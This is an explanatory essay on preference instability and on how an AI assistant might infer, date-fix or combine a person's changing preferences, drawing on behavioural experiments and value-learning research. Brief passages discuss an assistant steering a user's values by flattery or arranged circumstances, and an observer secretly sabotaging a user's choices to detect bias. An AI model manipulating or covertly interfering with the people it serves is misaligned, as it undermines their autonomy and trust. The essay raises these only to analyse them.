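Being hungry when choosing in advance raised the share of people who picked junk food by around 20 percentage points. The largest shift, from 26% to 70%, occurred among people who chose just after lunch both times. Hunger can't explain that shift, because their appetite was roughly the same on both dates. The difference was that the snack was in front of them the second time.

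Nearly all the switches were also from fruit to junk food. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit changed to junk food, while about five of the 101 who had chosen junk food changed to fruit. If the group's overall tastes had stayed the same, random error would have produced similar numbers of switches in each direction. Read and van Leeuwen doubt that the people who switched had misjudged themselves, since those who were equally hungry on both dates only had to consult their present appetite. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette.

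The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers used time of day as a stand-in for hunger, which they didn't measure. The first choice may also have influenced the second. Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had originally picked, and the researchers had to remind them that they could choose any of the snacks. If anything, this sense of obligation would make the switching look smaller than it was.

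### Work moves and money mostly doesn't

Snacks are tempting, so choices about other things may not shift as much. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, used dull tasks instead. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment with a $100 bonus for finishing. Participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute.

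In week 1, participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. In week 2, they divided them again, without seeing their earlier plans. The exchange rate between the two dates varied, so putting off one task might mean doing half a task or one and a half tasks later. Participants then had to carry out one of their divisions, chosen at random from either week.

To keep the participants' state the same, the researchers had everyone do ten tasks of each kind before making any decision, so they always chose with a fresh memory of how tedious the work was. The 80 people in the main analysis planned in week 1 to do an average of 26.59 tasks in week 2. When week 2 came, they assigned an average of 24.12 tasks to that day, about 9% fewer.

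To measure time-inconsistent discounting from this, the researchers used a model in which people give a task's effort full weight if they do it today and a fraction of that weight if they do it later. The fraction is 1 for someone who never revises a plan merely because the day has arrived. The researchers estimated it at 0.888 for work.

The same people also divided $20 between two payment dates three weeks apart. When the earlier date arrived, they divided another $20 between the same two dates. They moved only 47 cents towards the earlier payment, a shift too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated fraction for money was 0.974 using all the payment choices and 0.988 using only those with a three-week delay.

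A person could give the same answers to a questionnaire about money every month without having equally stable preferences about consumption. Someone who can borrow or draw on savings doesn't have to spend a payment when it arrives, so the payment date they choose needn't reveal when they want to spend. They can't use borrowing or savings to shift Greek transcription work to another date in the same way.

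People's stability in one domain also barely predicted their stability in the other. Across 75 people with complete data, the correlation between the work and money estimates was −0.05. When the researchers added the later weeks and classified each person as biased towards the present or not, they found a weak correlation of 0.24. A developer probably can't use one general test of consistency to find out whose preferences will last.

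Some people's answers moved in the opposite direction from the average. In their choices about work, 56% of participants put less weight on the future when the day arrived, but 29% put more on it. In week 4, participants could choose whether their early or their late division would be more likely to count. When the choice was free, 59% favoured the early one. These people had previously cut their planned work by an average of 3.58 tasks, compared with 0.89 for the rest. Hardly anyone would give up more than 25 cents for the commitment.

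### Wishes about the end of life

People write down instructions for medical treatment they may receive when they can no longer speak for themselves, so it matters whether their preferences last. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their preferences over time. They link the changes to passing influences such as health, emotional state and how well patients understood their prognosis. They recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions as they arise instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier.

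The review's "at least half" can't be compared directly with the 6% to 20% in the kidney experiment, because the review counts patients who changed at all. It found that instability was associated with the number of times researchers asked. Some of that association is arithmetic, since even a fairly steady person is likely to change at least once if asked often enough. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance of at least one change is 18% over two questions, 41% over five and 65% over ten.

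*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* shows how much shifts in people's answers depend on the subject of the question. The study followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an acute illness, with 82 participants at the start and 64 at the later assessments. Participants rated the importance of six aims: extending life, improving its quality, staying independent, being comfortable, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital.

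Only 61% of participants gave extending life a stable rating throughout, compared with at least 80% for each of the other five aims of care and 86% for comfort. They were also more likely to answer "don't know" about extending life. Asking about this aim is close to asking about the will to live, although someone can want to live and still not rate a longer life as an important aim of their care.

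The group's averages hide most of this movement. The share who rated extending life as important fell from 43% at the start to 32% at 12 weeks, then rose to 39% at 24 weeks. The first and last figures differ by only four points, but 39% of the individuals changed their rating at some point.

Ratings of comfort were more stable than ratings of extending life partly because participants agreed more about comfort. Between 82% and 89% of them rated it as important at each assessment. If they had answered at random in those proportions, about 65% would still have given the same rating all three times. Opinion on extending life was more evenly divided, so the equivalent figure is about 29%. Both ratings were more stable than random answers would have been, but the difference between them is smaller after accounting for chance agreement.

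Less is known about healthy people and about broader values. *Same, same, but different?* (Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman, 2021) reports that research on the stability of end-of-life preferences has largely concerned life-sustaining treatment for the seriously ill, or decisions about hypothetical illnesses. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found a similar focus in studies of older people. Most of the studies it reviewed asked about specific treatments, only four asked about general goals of care, and most participants were white people living at home in North America or Europe. A patient might well change their mind about a ventilator while keeping the same view of what makes life worth living, and a study that asks only about ventilators would record only the change.

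### Hours, months and years

The studies measure different quantities, so the last column of this table can't be read as a single scale:

| What people judged | Time between questions | How far the answers moved |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia in childbirth | From a month before the birth to a month after | Towards pain relief in active labour, then back |
| Fruit or junk food | One week | About 71% of those who chose fruit switched, and 5% of those who chose junk food |
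| Work now or later | One week | 9% fewer tasks on the day than planned |
| Money now or later | Three weeks | 47 cents out of $20 |
| Who gets a kidney | Minutes to about two weeks | 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one |
| Importance of extending life | 24 weeks, three assessments | 39% changed their rating |
| Importance of comfort | 24 weeks, three assessments | 14% changed their rating |

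Preferences that change within hours depend on physical states such as hunger, or on an outcome that is about to happen, and they tend to change back. For these preferences, the time between two questions matters less than whether the circumstances match. Someone asked about snacks after lunch on two Mondays a year apart may give more consistent answers than someone asked at one o'clock and again at five on the same day.

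None of the figures in the table covers more than about six months, so they shouldn't be extrapolated to changes over years. If an answer fluctuates around a fixed preference so that two samples of it disagree 10% of the time, they will disagree that often whether they are taken a week or a decade apart. Another answer might have a 5% chance each year of switching to the opposite view and staying there until the next switch. The chance of a change over a week is then about 0.1%, too small to notice in a two-week experiment, but the chance that the answer differs from the original after ten years is about 33%. Short experiments detect the first pattern well but almost always miss the second, which matters more for a system that will act for someone over decades. The research on ageing that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that such slow changes are common, but it doesn't provide a comparable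 rate.

Most of the answers that hardly changed were to questions on which people largely agree. Comfort appeals to nearly everyone, and in the easiest kidney pairs one patient was better on seven features out of eight. Across the repeated pairs in the kidney experiment, participants changed their own answers more often on the pairs where they disagreed more with one another. An extraction procedure is therefore likely to be most stable on questions whose answers a developer could have guessed without asking, and least stable where the person's own view would have made a difference.

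## Can a procedure tell a change of values from noise or a lapse?

Suppose Nadia orders curry on Monday and soup on Tuesday, from the same menu at the same prices. On Wednesday, an AI assistant has to order for her. It can order a single meal, place a month-long standing order that the caterer won't change, or let the kitchen send whichever dish it has more of. The right choice depends on why she switched, and at least four explanations fit:

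| Explanation | What it supposes about Nadia | What the assistant should do on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed utility function that mentions the day | She likes curry on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and soup on other days | Order one curry |
| Two successive utility functions | She preferred curry until Monday night and has preferred soup ever since | Place a standing order for soup |
| One utility function and a flawed planner | She always prefers curry, but had a lapse on Tuesday and chose against her own preference | Place a standing order for curry |
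| One utility function and noise | She likes both dishes equally and picks at random | Let the kitchen decide |

Her two orders don't favour any of the four explanations if we judge each by the probability it would have given those orders before Monday. The fourth gives them a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who thought her tastes depended on the day, but didn't know which dish went with which day, would have considered four patterns equally likely and given this one a probability of 0.25 too. The same goes for someone who expected a change of taste or a lapse but didn't know which dish or day it would involve. The first three explanations predict her orders with certainty only because we filled in their details after seeing what she ordered.

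If Nadia alternated between curry and soup for a month, the first explanation would seem more plausible. She could still be a curry lover who has a lapse every second day.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate what a person wants from how they act on it. A reward function R describes what the person wants. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will, and an observer sees only the policy, p(R) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, the paper assumes the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would add no information.

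They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. Nadia never orders pasta, but her orders are therefore still compatible with her loving it, if she plans badly enough.

Caution doesn't help much either. An action's regret is the difference between the best reward Nadia could have had and the reward she gets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Her behaviour hasn't ruled out any reward function, including that one.

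Scientists often choose the simplest of many explanations for the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be. In the first, Nadia wants nothing, and her planner produces her orders regardless. In the second, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always takes the largest immediate reward. In the third, she gets −1 for whatever she actually does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

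These explanations are short because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, since running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. A sensible explanation probably needs to be longer, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision. For instance, having just seen an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation must be longer but don't prove it, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

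The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that expresses the sensible explanation in one character. The result therefore holds only for languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't get rid of the absurd explanations.

Ruling out absurd explanations by hand, such as that Nadia is trying to eat badly, doesn't settle which sensible explanation is right. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any explanation gives another that predicts the same behaviour, because the two changes cancel out. For example, "she prefers curry and had a lapse on Tuesday" becomes "she prefers soup and had a lapse on Monday". The second explanation is about as simple as the first and isn't absurd, but it implies the opposite standing order.

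People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions and say that no amount of observation can supply them.

### What each remedy assumes

Every method that gets from choices to preferences adds assumptions of this kind:

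| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Treat every choice as the best one for the person | People never have lapses |
| Allow for random error | Errors follow no pattern, and the better option is always the likelier choice |
| Fix the reward of one option in each situation | The analyst already knows that reward |
| Watch the person in two different environments | The person wants the same things in both |
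| Model particular biases | Lapses take only the forms on the analyst's list |
| Look inside the agent | The analyst can tell what its internal states represent |

Even if we assume that a person plans well, their choices don't determine a unique reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review methods from economics and machine learning that model choices as the best available, apart from passing influences that the analyst can't see. They point out that a trivial reward function, which rewards each choice by the logarithm of its probability, reproduces any behaviour perfectly. If Nadia picks curry 80% of the time and soup 20%, the reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for curry and log 0.2 = −1.61 for soup, and the usual formula converts these numbers back into 80% and 20%. This reward function may still give wrong predictions in a new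 environment, because it mixes what she wants with the consequences her actions had in the old one.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two environments can solve this problem if actions have different enough consequences in each. The reward function is then known except for an added constant. But a person usually experiences two environments on different dates. An analyst who compares Nadia's behaviour in January with her behaviour somewhere else in March must assume that her wants didn't change, so this method can't test whether they did.

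### When a lapse looks like success

Choices that involve waiting are ambiguous in another way, even to an observer who knows the person's discount rule and amount of random error. Skalse and Abate work out what such an observer can learn about a person who doesn't discount exponentially. The frequencies of the person's choices show how much better each action seemed than the alternatives, but not how good the situation was overall. This leaves one number undetermined for each situation, both for people who ignore their future changes of mind and for people who foresee them. Adjusting those numbers shifts reward between earlier and later steps.

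In the earlier gym example, the rewards are −1, −16 and 30. Someone who doesn't foresee their change of mind values buying the membership at 1, so they buy it. Later they value working out at −1, so they go home.

Suppose a second person likes buying memberships (a reward of 1), slightly dislikes working out (−1) and gets nothing from it afterwards. Buying is then worth 1 and working out −1, the same as for the first person. If both people use the same discount rule and make random errors at the same rate, they will behave identically. An assistant might try to correct for their impatience by discounting exponentially, with γ = 0.9. The full plan is then worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 to the first person, so going home is a lapse and the assistant should encourage them to work out. For the second person, the full plan is worth only 0.1, while buying the membership and going home is worth 1,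 so going home is what they wanted.

Economists face the same difficulty when they try to detect present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) discusses an example by the economist Richard Thaler that looks like a reversal of preferences. Utilities that change over time explain it just as well, with no inconsistency in the person's discounting, so an analyst who wants to find present bias has to restrict how utilities can vary. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) reports that data on when people act aren't enough to test their time preferences. Even with richer data and the assumption that people foresee their own bias, its method finds only a range of possible discount rates and biases.

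### Inference with a list of mistakes

Evans and colleagues make progress by specifying in advance what kinds of mistakes a person can make. Their simulated agents look for somewhere to eat on a small grid of streets. An agent may discount hyperbolically, hold false beliefs (for example, that a closed noodle shop is open) or make random errors. These errors follow the Boltzmann model, with α in place of β, and k again sets how impatient the agent is. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting but less satisfying afterwards.

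A full description of an agent consists of its utilities, beliefs, k, α and type (whether it discounts and, if so, whether it foresees its own changes of mind). The program first treats all values within set ranges as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each full description.

In one case, an agent sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The program infers either that the agent makes large random errors or that it failed to foresee the temptation. On the second reading, the agent must prefer the café enough to set off towards it, but not enough to resist the doughnuts. In another case, an agent takes a longer route to the café. If it knows which restaurants are open, it may be avoiding the doughnut shop because it knows it would give in.

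The researchers also asked people to interpret these routes. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier meals that suggested a preference for the café, then rated several explanations of a new route. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest, above a desire for variety or a simple preference for doughnuts or a long walk. In the second, people saw no earlier meals and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the direct route and 40 for the detour. The program's three leading explanations for each route matched the participants', and false beliefs and ordinary tastes ranked above temptation for both the program and the participants.

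The third experiment used the agent that ate doughnuts twice and visited the café once. Of 50 people, 54% concluded that it preferred the café, close to the program's probability of 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 points either way, so they may have been evenly split. The two figures also measure different things, since 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is the program's confidence in one conclusion.

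Agreement with human judges suggests only that the program shares their normative assumptions, which could still be wrong. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs other standards for evaluating these programs. The probability of 0.59 also depends on what the program assumes at the start, and it rises if the program initially treats large random errors as less likely.

The more serious limitation for Nadia's case is that the program keeps the agent's utilities fixed. It could attribute her soup to a lapse, a false belief or noise, but not to a change of values. Someone could add that option, but would then need to estimate how often people's values change compared with how often they have lapses. With a record as short as hers, that estimate would largely decide the result.

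### Questions that adapt to old answers

In some procedures, each question depends on earlier answers, which usually yields more information from fewer questions. Outdated answers can then affect both the conclusions and the choice of later questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated agents who answered up to 50 questions and switched preferences after the 10th, 20th or 30th. Each question was a choice between two cases, described by 5 or 10 features, and the agents chose by adding up the weighted features.

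The researchers tried several kinds of switch. An agent might start relying only on its most important feature or only on a randomly chosen one, go from using one feature to using all of them, or adopt an entirely new set of weights. The researchers compared two adaptive methods with one that asked random questions, and measured how well each predicted an agent's answers to 1,000 new comparisons. Each result is an average over 50 agents.

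Before the switch, the adaptive methods were always more accurate than random questioning. Afterwards, the results depended on how many features the choices had. With 5 features, the better adaptive method often became more accurate than random questioning again. It did so within 10 questions when agents narrowed their attention to their most important feature after question 10. With 10 features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did no better than random questioning for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. They also recovered poorly with 10 features when agents adopted an entirely new set of weights.

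None of the methods in these simulations checks whether a switch has happened. They fit one set of weights to all the answers, counting those from before the switch as much as those from after it. A method that counted recent answers more heavily might recover faster, but it would also be more easily misled by a run of recent lapses.

Keswani and colleagues also simulated two kinds of noise. In the first, the agent weighs the features the same way every time but makes errors when comparing the totals. The better adaptive method outperformed random questioning even when these errors were large. In the second, the weights themselves vary from question to question, and adaptive questioning helped only when the variation was small. Treating every inconsistency as an error in answering would therefore be risky for people like the least stable participants in the kidney experiment, whose weights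 seemed to shift between sessions.

### What more evidence can settle

Repeating the question is most useful for ruling out noise. If Nadia picks at random, the chance that she orders soup on each of the next eight days is only 1 in 256. If her taste has changed lastingly, we would expect her to order it every day.

Telling a change from a lapse depends on how common each is. Suppose her tastes change on 1% of days and she has lapses on 10% of days, independently of each other. After one soup, a lapse is about 11 times as likely as a change. After two in a row, the two explanations are about equally likely, and after three, a change is about seven times as likely as three separate lapses. But real lapses often come in runs. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A procedure that treated consistency as a sign of real preference would conclude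 that this person wants to smoke, and would buy them cigarettes.

Asking the smoker for their reasons would reveal the wish to quit. Nadia might similarly say "I've gone off curry" or "I only took the soup because the queue was shorter", and each answer would support a different explanation. But to use her answer, the assistant has to assume that she understands herself and is telling the truth. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, what she says is part of her policy, so their theorem applies to it too. Her answer may also depend on when she is asked. On Wednesday she might call the soup a lapse, and a month later she might say that the curry had been the mistake.

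Knowing her circumstances can help distinguish between explanations that fit her answers equally well. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026) examines Italian households after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. People gave more impatient answers in surveys, which could mean that they cared less about the future or that they were short of money. Greater impatience should make a household spend more now, while a loss of income should make it spend the same or less. The researchers compared households that felt the earthquake but had no damage to their homes with similar households that didn't feel it. Among those with enough savings to choose freely, spending on everyday goods and services rose by 11% relative to the comparison group. The researchers conclude that people had become more impatient.

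Part of that impatience might have come from a belief that life was now more dangerous. The researchers calculate that this belief would explain the answers only if a 40-year-old expected to lose half of their remaining years, although they accept that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. They think stress is the most likely cause. The higher spending lasted about three years, and one could describe the result as a new attitude to the future or as a temporary lapse caused by stress. The spending figures fit both descriptions, but only the second gives an assistant a reason to protect people's savings from their own spending.

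An observer could run experiments instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options that may succeed or fail each time. The observer sees which option the user chooses but not whether it succeeds. Suppose two options succeed 40% and 20% of the time, and the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. To the user, the options then appear to succeed 70% and 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded that often would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so the observer can't tell the two users apart however long it watches.

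The researchers prove that an observer can detect one kind of bias, the tendency to dismiss evidence against an existing belief, by secretly making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, but a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. Few people would want an assistant to sabotage their plans this way. The test can also fail for a bias that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs, and it assumes that users care only about success, since someone might otherwise keep choosing a failing option because they like it.

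Looking inside the agent could also help when its behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who decides to match her opponent's bet. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She acts the same way in both cases, though her goals are opposite. If she were a computer program, her code could show whether she was calculating the odds from the cards or reading her opponent's behaviour. For a human player, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represented the cards and which represented the opponent.

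If all of this evidence showed that Nadia stopped liking curry on Monday night, the assistant would know what she wanted on each day. But if she had paid for a month of curry on Monday and told the assistant not to let her cancel, it would still need a target date, like the caterer.

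## Can one date be fixed, or several dates combined?

Nadia's assistant could use her preferences from a single date. If it uses Monday's, she gets curry all month, and if it uses Tuesday's, she gets soup. It could also combine her preferences from several dates, as a teacher averages a term's marks. Either way it gets a definite answer, but someone first has to choose the date or decide how much each date counts.

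### A utility function for one moment

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda fixes the date at the start. It takes a person at or around a time t and aims to construct a utility function that adequately represents what they want at t. Armstrong describes this as constructing a utility function because he doubts that anyone already has a complete one that could be discovered.

Armstrong builds it from partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations in the person's own mental model of the world that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Its weight reflects how strongly the person feels. Armstrong looks for these preferences in people's minds because he and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone is consistent with any goal. He accepts that counting features of a mental model as preferences is itself a normative assumption.

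Few of a person's preferences are active at any given moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong notes that while writing he is thinking about how to explain his idea, not about his moral views or taste in music, though he could report either if asked. He therefore also counts the answers a person would give to one-step hypotheticals, the brief prompts he had proposed for mapping people's values. The prompts need to be short, like "Imagine that you and your family are in space", because a long story could create the preference it was supposed to reveal.

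For the same reason, the agenda admits conditional preferences only if a short experience could meet their condition. A wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would bring the long stories back in. Armstrong hopes other considerations, such as the fact that many incompatible theories can sound convincing, will cancel out that wish.

The remaining steps turn this collection into one function:

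1. Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
2. Put the results on a common scale, with less weight for preferences about very unfamiliar situations.
3. Let meta-preferences raise or lower the weights. If someone wants to be more generous, their generous impulses count for more.
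4. Add everything up. Armstrong expects compromises to emerge from the sum, because two preferences rarely conflict in every possible outcome.

Here is a much simplified version for Nadia's dinner. On 5 June, her wish for a filling meal favours curry and has a weight of 4, while her wish to eat lightly favours soup and has a weight of 3. A meta-preference for healthy habits raises the second weight by half, to 4.5, so soup wins by 4.5 to 4. On 12 June, she is hungry and her wish for a filling meal has a weight of 8, so curry wins by 8 to 4.5. Armstrong's rules permit this because a mild meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary preference.

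Fixing t removes the problem of change by definition, since later preferences no longer count. They can still serve as evidence about preferences at t, which Armstrong allows if someone has a good theory of how people's preferences change. But the procedure needs t as an input. Using Nadia's meta-preferences to choose it would be circular, since on each of the two dates she might want the caterer to follow the wishes she has that day.

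Armstrong wants a fixed function because he expects human preferences to stabilise before long anyway, and he would rather begin with a stable synthesis than let unstable preferences change until they settle. Yet he recognises that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and he has no complete way to preserve it. Learning new facts, taking a job or joining an alliance can change what someone does without changing the function. Deeper change is harder to accommodate. He thinks a slider that gradually made people less selfish would be a cheat, because they would already know where they would end up.

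Fixing a single date t doesn't produce a single answer, either. Someone who prefers "natural" food may mean that it is healthy, traditional or non-polluting, and new technology can produce food that has one of these qualities without the others. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that an old concept sometimes has one real successor in a new setting and sometimes several. The agenda leaves many such choices open, in the hope that any reasonable way of making them will avoid disaster.

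*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* questions the third step. It argues that people are unreliable guides to how a machine should combine their preferences, and often endorse principles that would be disastrous in practice. If that's right, adding more layers of meta-preference could make the result worse. Armstrong put the chance that his approach could lead to safe AI at 10% or a little more, but he was 95% confident that some of the ideas would help other approaches.

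### How long is a moment?

Armstrong considers replacing the preferences at time t with an average over a period around it, because people's wishes vary within a day without making them feel they have become someone else. A short period gives too much influence to momentary urges, while a longer one leaves more time for drift and manipulation.

The first part of this trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose Nadia rates curry every day. Her underlying rating rises by 0.5 a day, and each answer also contains random noise with a variance of 16, independent from day to day. An analyst averages her last n answers, including today's, to estimate today's underlying rating. The noise in the average has a variance of 16/n. The average also lags behind, because its typical answer is (n − 1)/2 days old. The mean squared error is therefore

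16/n + (0.5 × (n − 1)/2)².

| Days averaged | From noise | From drift | Total error for today's rating | Total error for her average rating over the last 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 38.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 22.6 | 23.4 | 0.8 |

Five days is the best period for estimating today's rating. If Nadia's tastes drifted ten times more slowly, the best period would be about 24 days. The analyst could also fit a straight line through 20 answers and use its value for today, which would cut the error to about 3. Averaging helps less if the same noise affects every answer. If someone is always hungry when asked, averaging five answers doesn't remove the effect of hunger.

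These improvements assume that today's rating is the right target. The last column uses the same answers and drift, but the target is Nadia's average rating over the past 20 days. With that target, the 20-day average is by far the best estimate and today's answer is the worst. If two analysts chose different targets, one would call the other's method badly inaccurate, and nothing in Nadia's answers could show which target was right.

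Manipulation is harder to account for in the formula. *Our values are underdefined changeable and manipulable* points out that if people's future values depend on accidents of circumstance, a sufficiently powerful agent can steer those values by arranging the circumstances. A ten-year window contains many more circumstances to arrange than a five-day one. An analyst who only averages answers can't tell whether a rise of 0.5 a day comes from Nadia learning to cook or from her assistant flattering her taste for curry.

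### Letting old answers fade

A procedure can keep all the answers but count recent ones more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for language models. They modify direct preference optimisation, which normally treats all comparisons alike and so mistakes a change in preferences for noisy labels. In their version, the reward that explains people's choices can differ at each time step, and a comparison made at step t has a training weight of

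γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, which they used in many of their experiments, the newest comparison has a weight of 1 and a comparison from 50 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.08.

The tests of the modified method used preferences that were deliberately made to drift. In one dataset, answers to survey questions about global issues shifted in 100 steps from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. The modified method picked the currently preferred answer more than 60% of the time, while methods that ignored dates did so about 55% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so neither did very well. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference.

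In another dataset, one reward model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. When most labels changed and the switch came late, the accuracy gap between the modified and ordinary methods reached 20%, because the ordinary methods mostly learned the old preferences. Without drift, the modified method did as well as the original.

When a method allows for changing preferences, its proven error limit shrinks more slowly as data is added. The upper limit that Son and colleagues prove for their method's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while comparable limits for methods that assume fixed preferences shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data with their method, compared with four times as much for methods that assume fixed preferences. Their choice of γ in the proof also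 depends on a known upper bound on the total change in preferences, which a developer working with real people would have to guess.

The researchers state that they consider present preferences the most important. They scored every prediction against the final time step, so the experiments measure how well the method tracks recent preferences but can't show whether those preferences deserve priority. They also acknowledge that future users will use a model trained on earlier preferences, since the deployed model doesn't keep learning.

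Favouring recent choices has a further drawback when an outcome is approaching, because the latest choice is often the one made closest to temptation. In the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting, a procedure that strongly favours recent answers will select the 50 on day 10, however many times the agent asked for the 100 beforehand, and it would also give the smoker another cigarette. The view that the agent's last choice should decide needs a separate argument, because the exponential weight was chosen to track drift.

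### Treating one person as several

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to a person's values at every date. He summarises the proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), on the blog Open for Debate. He had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. His values beforehand might favour remaining child-free, while his values as a parent might favour having adopted, so he couldn't use his values to decide which set to follow.

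Pettigrew answers by treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the whole group until the next self takes over. It has to give some weight to future selves, because they will live with the results. It may also owe something to past selves, if they made sacrifices that put it where it is now. So it can be rational to adopt a child without currently wanting one.

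He doesn't say exactly how much weight each self should get, and he thinks the present self may be allowed a bit more than the others. That permission can make the result depend on the date. Take another of his examples, emigration, which research suggests moves people's values towards those of their new country. Suppose someone's present self rates life abroad 4 points below life at home, while the self they would become abroad rates it 3 points above. Each self, when it is in charge, gives itself a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4:

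| When the person decides | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before leaving | 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 3 = −1.2 | Stay at home |
| After some years abroad | 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × 3 = 0.2 | Stay abroad |

Both rows use the same ratings and the same rule. The results differ only because the extra weight goes to whoever is deciding. Debts to past selves could have a similar effect, since someone who has made more sacrifices by 50 than by 30 will owe more at 50.

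An AI assistant could avoid the first of these problems. Even if people may favour their current selves a little when they decide for their other selves, an assistant isn't one of those selves and has no obvious reason to copy the favouritism. If it weights the selves equally, life abroad scores −0.5 on either date. But the assistant still has to forecast what the later self will value, and its forecasts may change. It also has to decide whether to count a self that will exist only if the person moves.

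The equally weighted result also depends on the scale of each self's numbers. Doubling all the later self's numbers would change the result from −0.5 to +1 without changing that self's preferences. Extracting each self's utilities separately doesn't show how a point for one compares with a point for the other, so the assistant needs some further way to compare them, as it would if it were deciding for two different people.

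Scores from different dates don't have to be combined by adding them. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, imagine an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten restaurants, an evaluator counts how often each friend has been to their preferred type. The evaluator treats each friend at each count as a separate individual and multiplies all the scores together.

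Multiplying scores instead of adding them protects anyone who would otherwise get nothing. If one plan gives two versions of Nadia scores of 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 and 4, the first has the higher sum (10 against 8) but the second has the higher product (16 against 0). Klassen and colleagues also allow an evaluator to count scores after every step or only at the end. The timing matters because a plan that looks fair at the end may have neglected someone for years. They leave open which rule and which schedule suit people best.

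### Keeping only what no choice contradicts

Nobody knows how to justify the numbers used to weight a person's preferences at different dates. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) avoids weights by ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, it leaves them unranked.

Suppose the agent that can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 12 is also offered a third option of 20 on day 10. On every day up to day 10, the agent prefers both larger rewards to the 20, so the rule ranks both above it. The rule doesn't rank the 50 against the 100, because the agent picks the 100 on day 0 and the 50 on day 10. An assistant that follows the rule won't deliver the 20 while either larger reward is available, but it can't use the rule to choose between those two.

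Writing the date into the options could remove the conflict. "The 100, chosen by the agent on day 0" and "the 50, chosen by the agent on day 10" would then be different options, so the agent would not have reversed a preference. Bernheim and Rangel reject this because it makes the agent's choices useless to anyone deciding on its behalf. An assistant can offer only "the 100, chosen by the assistant", and the agent has never expressed a preference about that. They treat hunger differently because it affects the experience of eating no matter who orders the food. If Nadia wants curry when hungry and soup when full, they would describe an option by what she eats in each state, so her choices needn't conflict.

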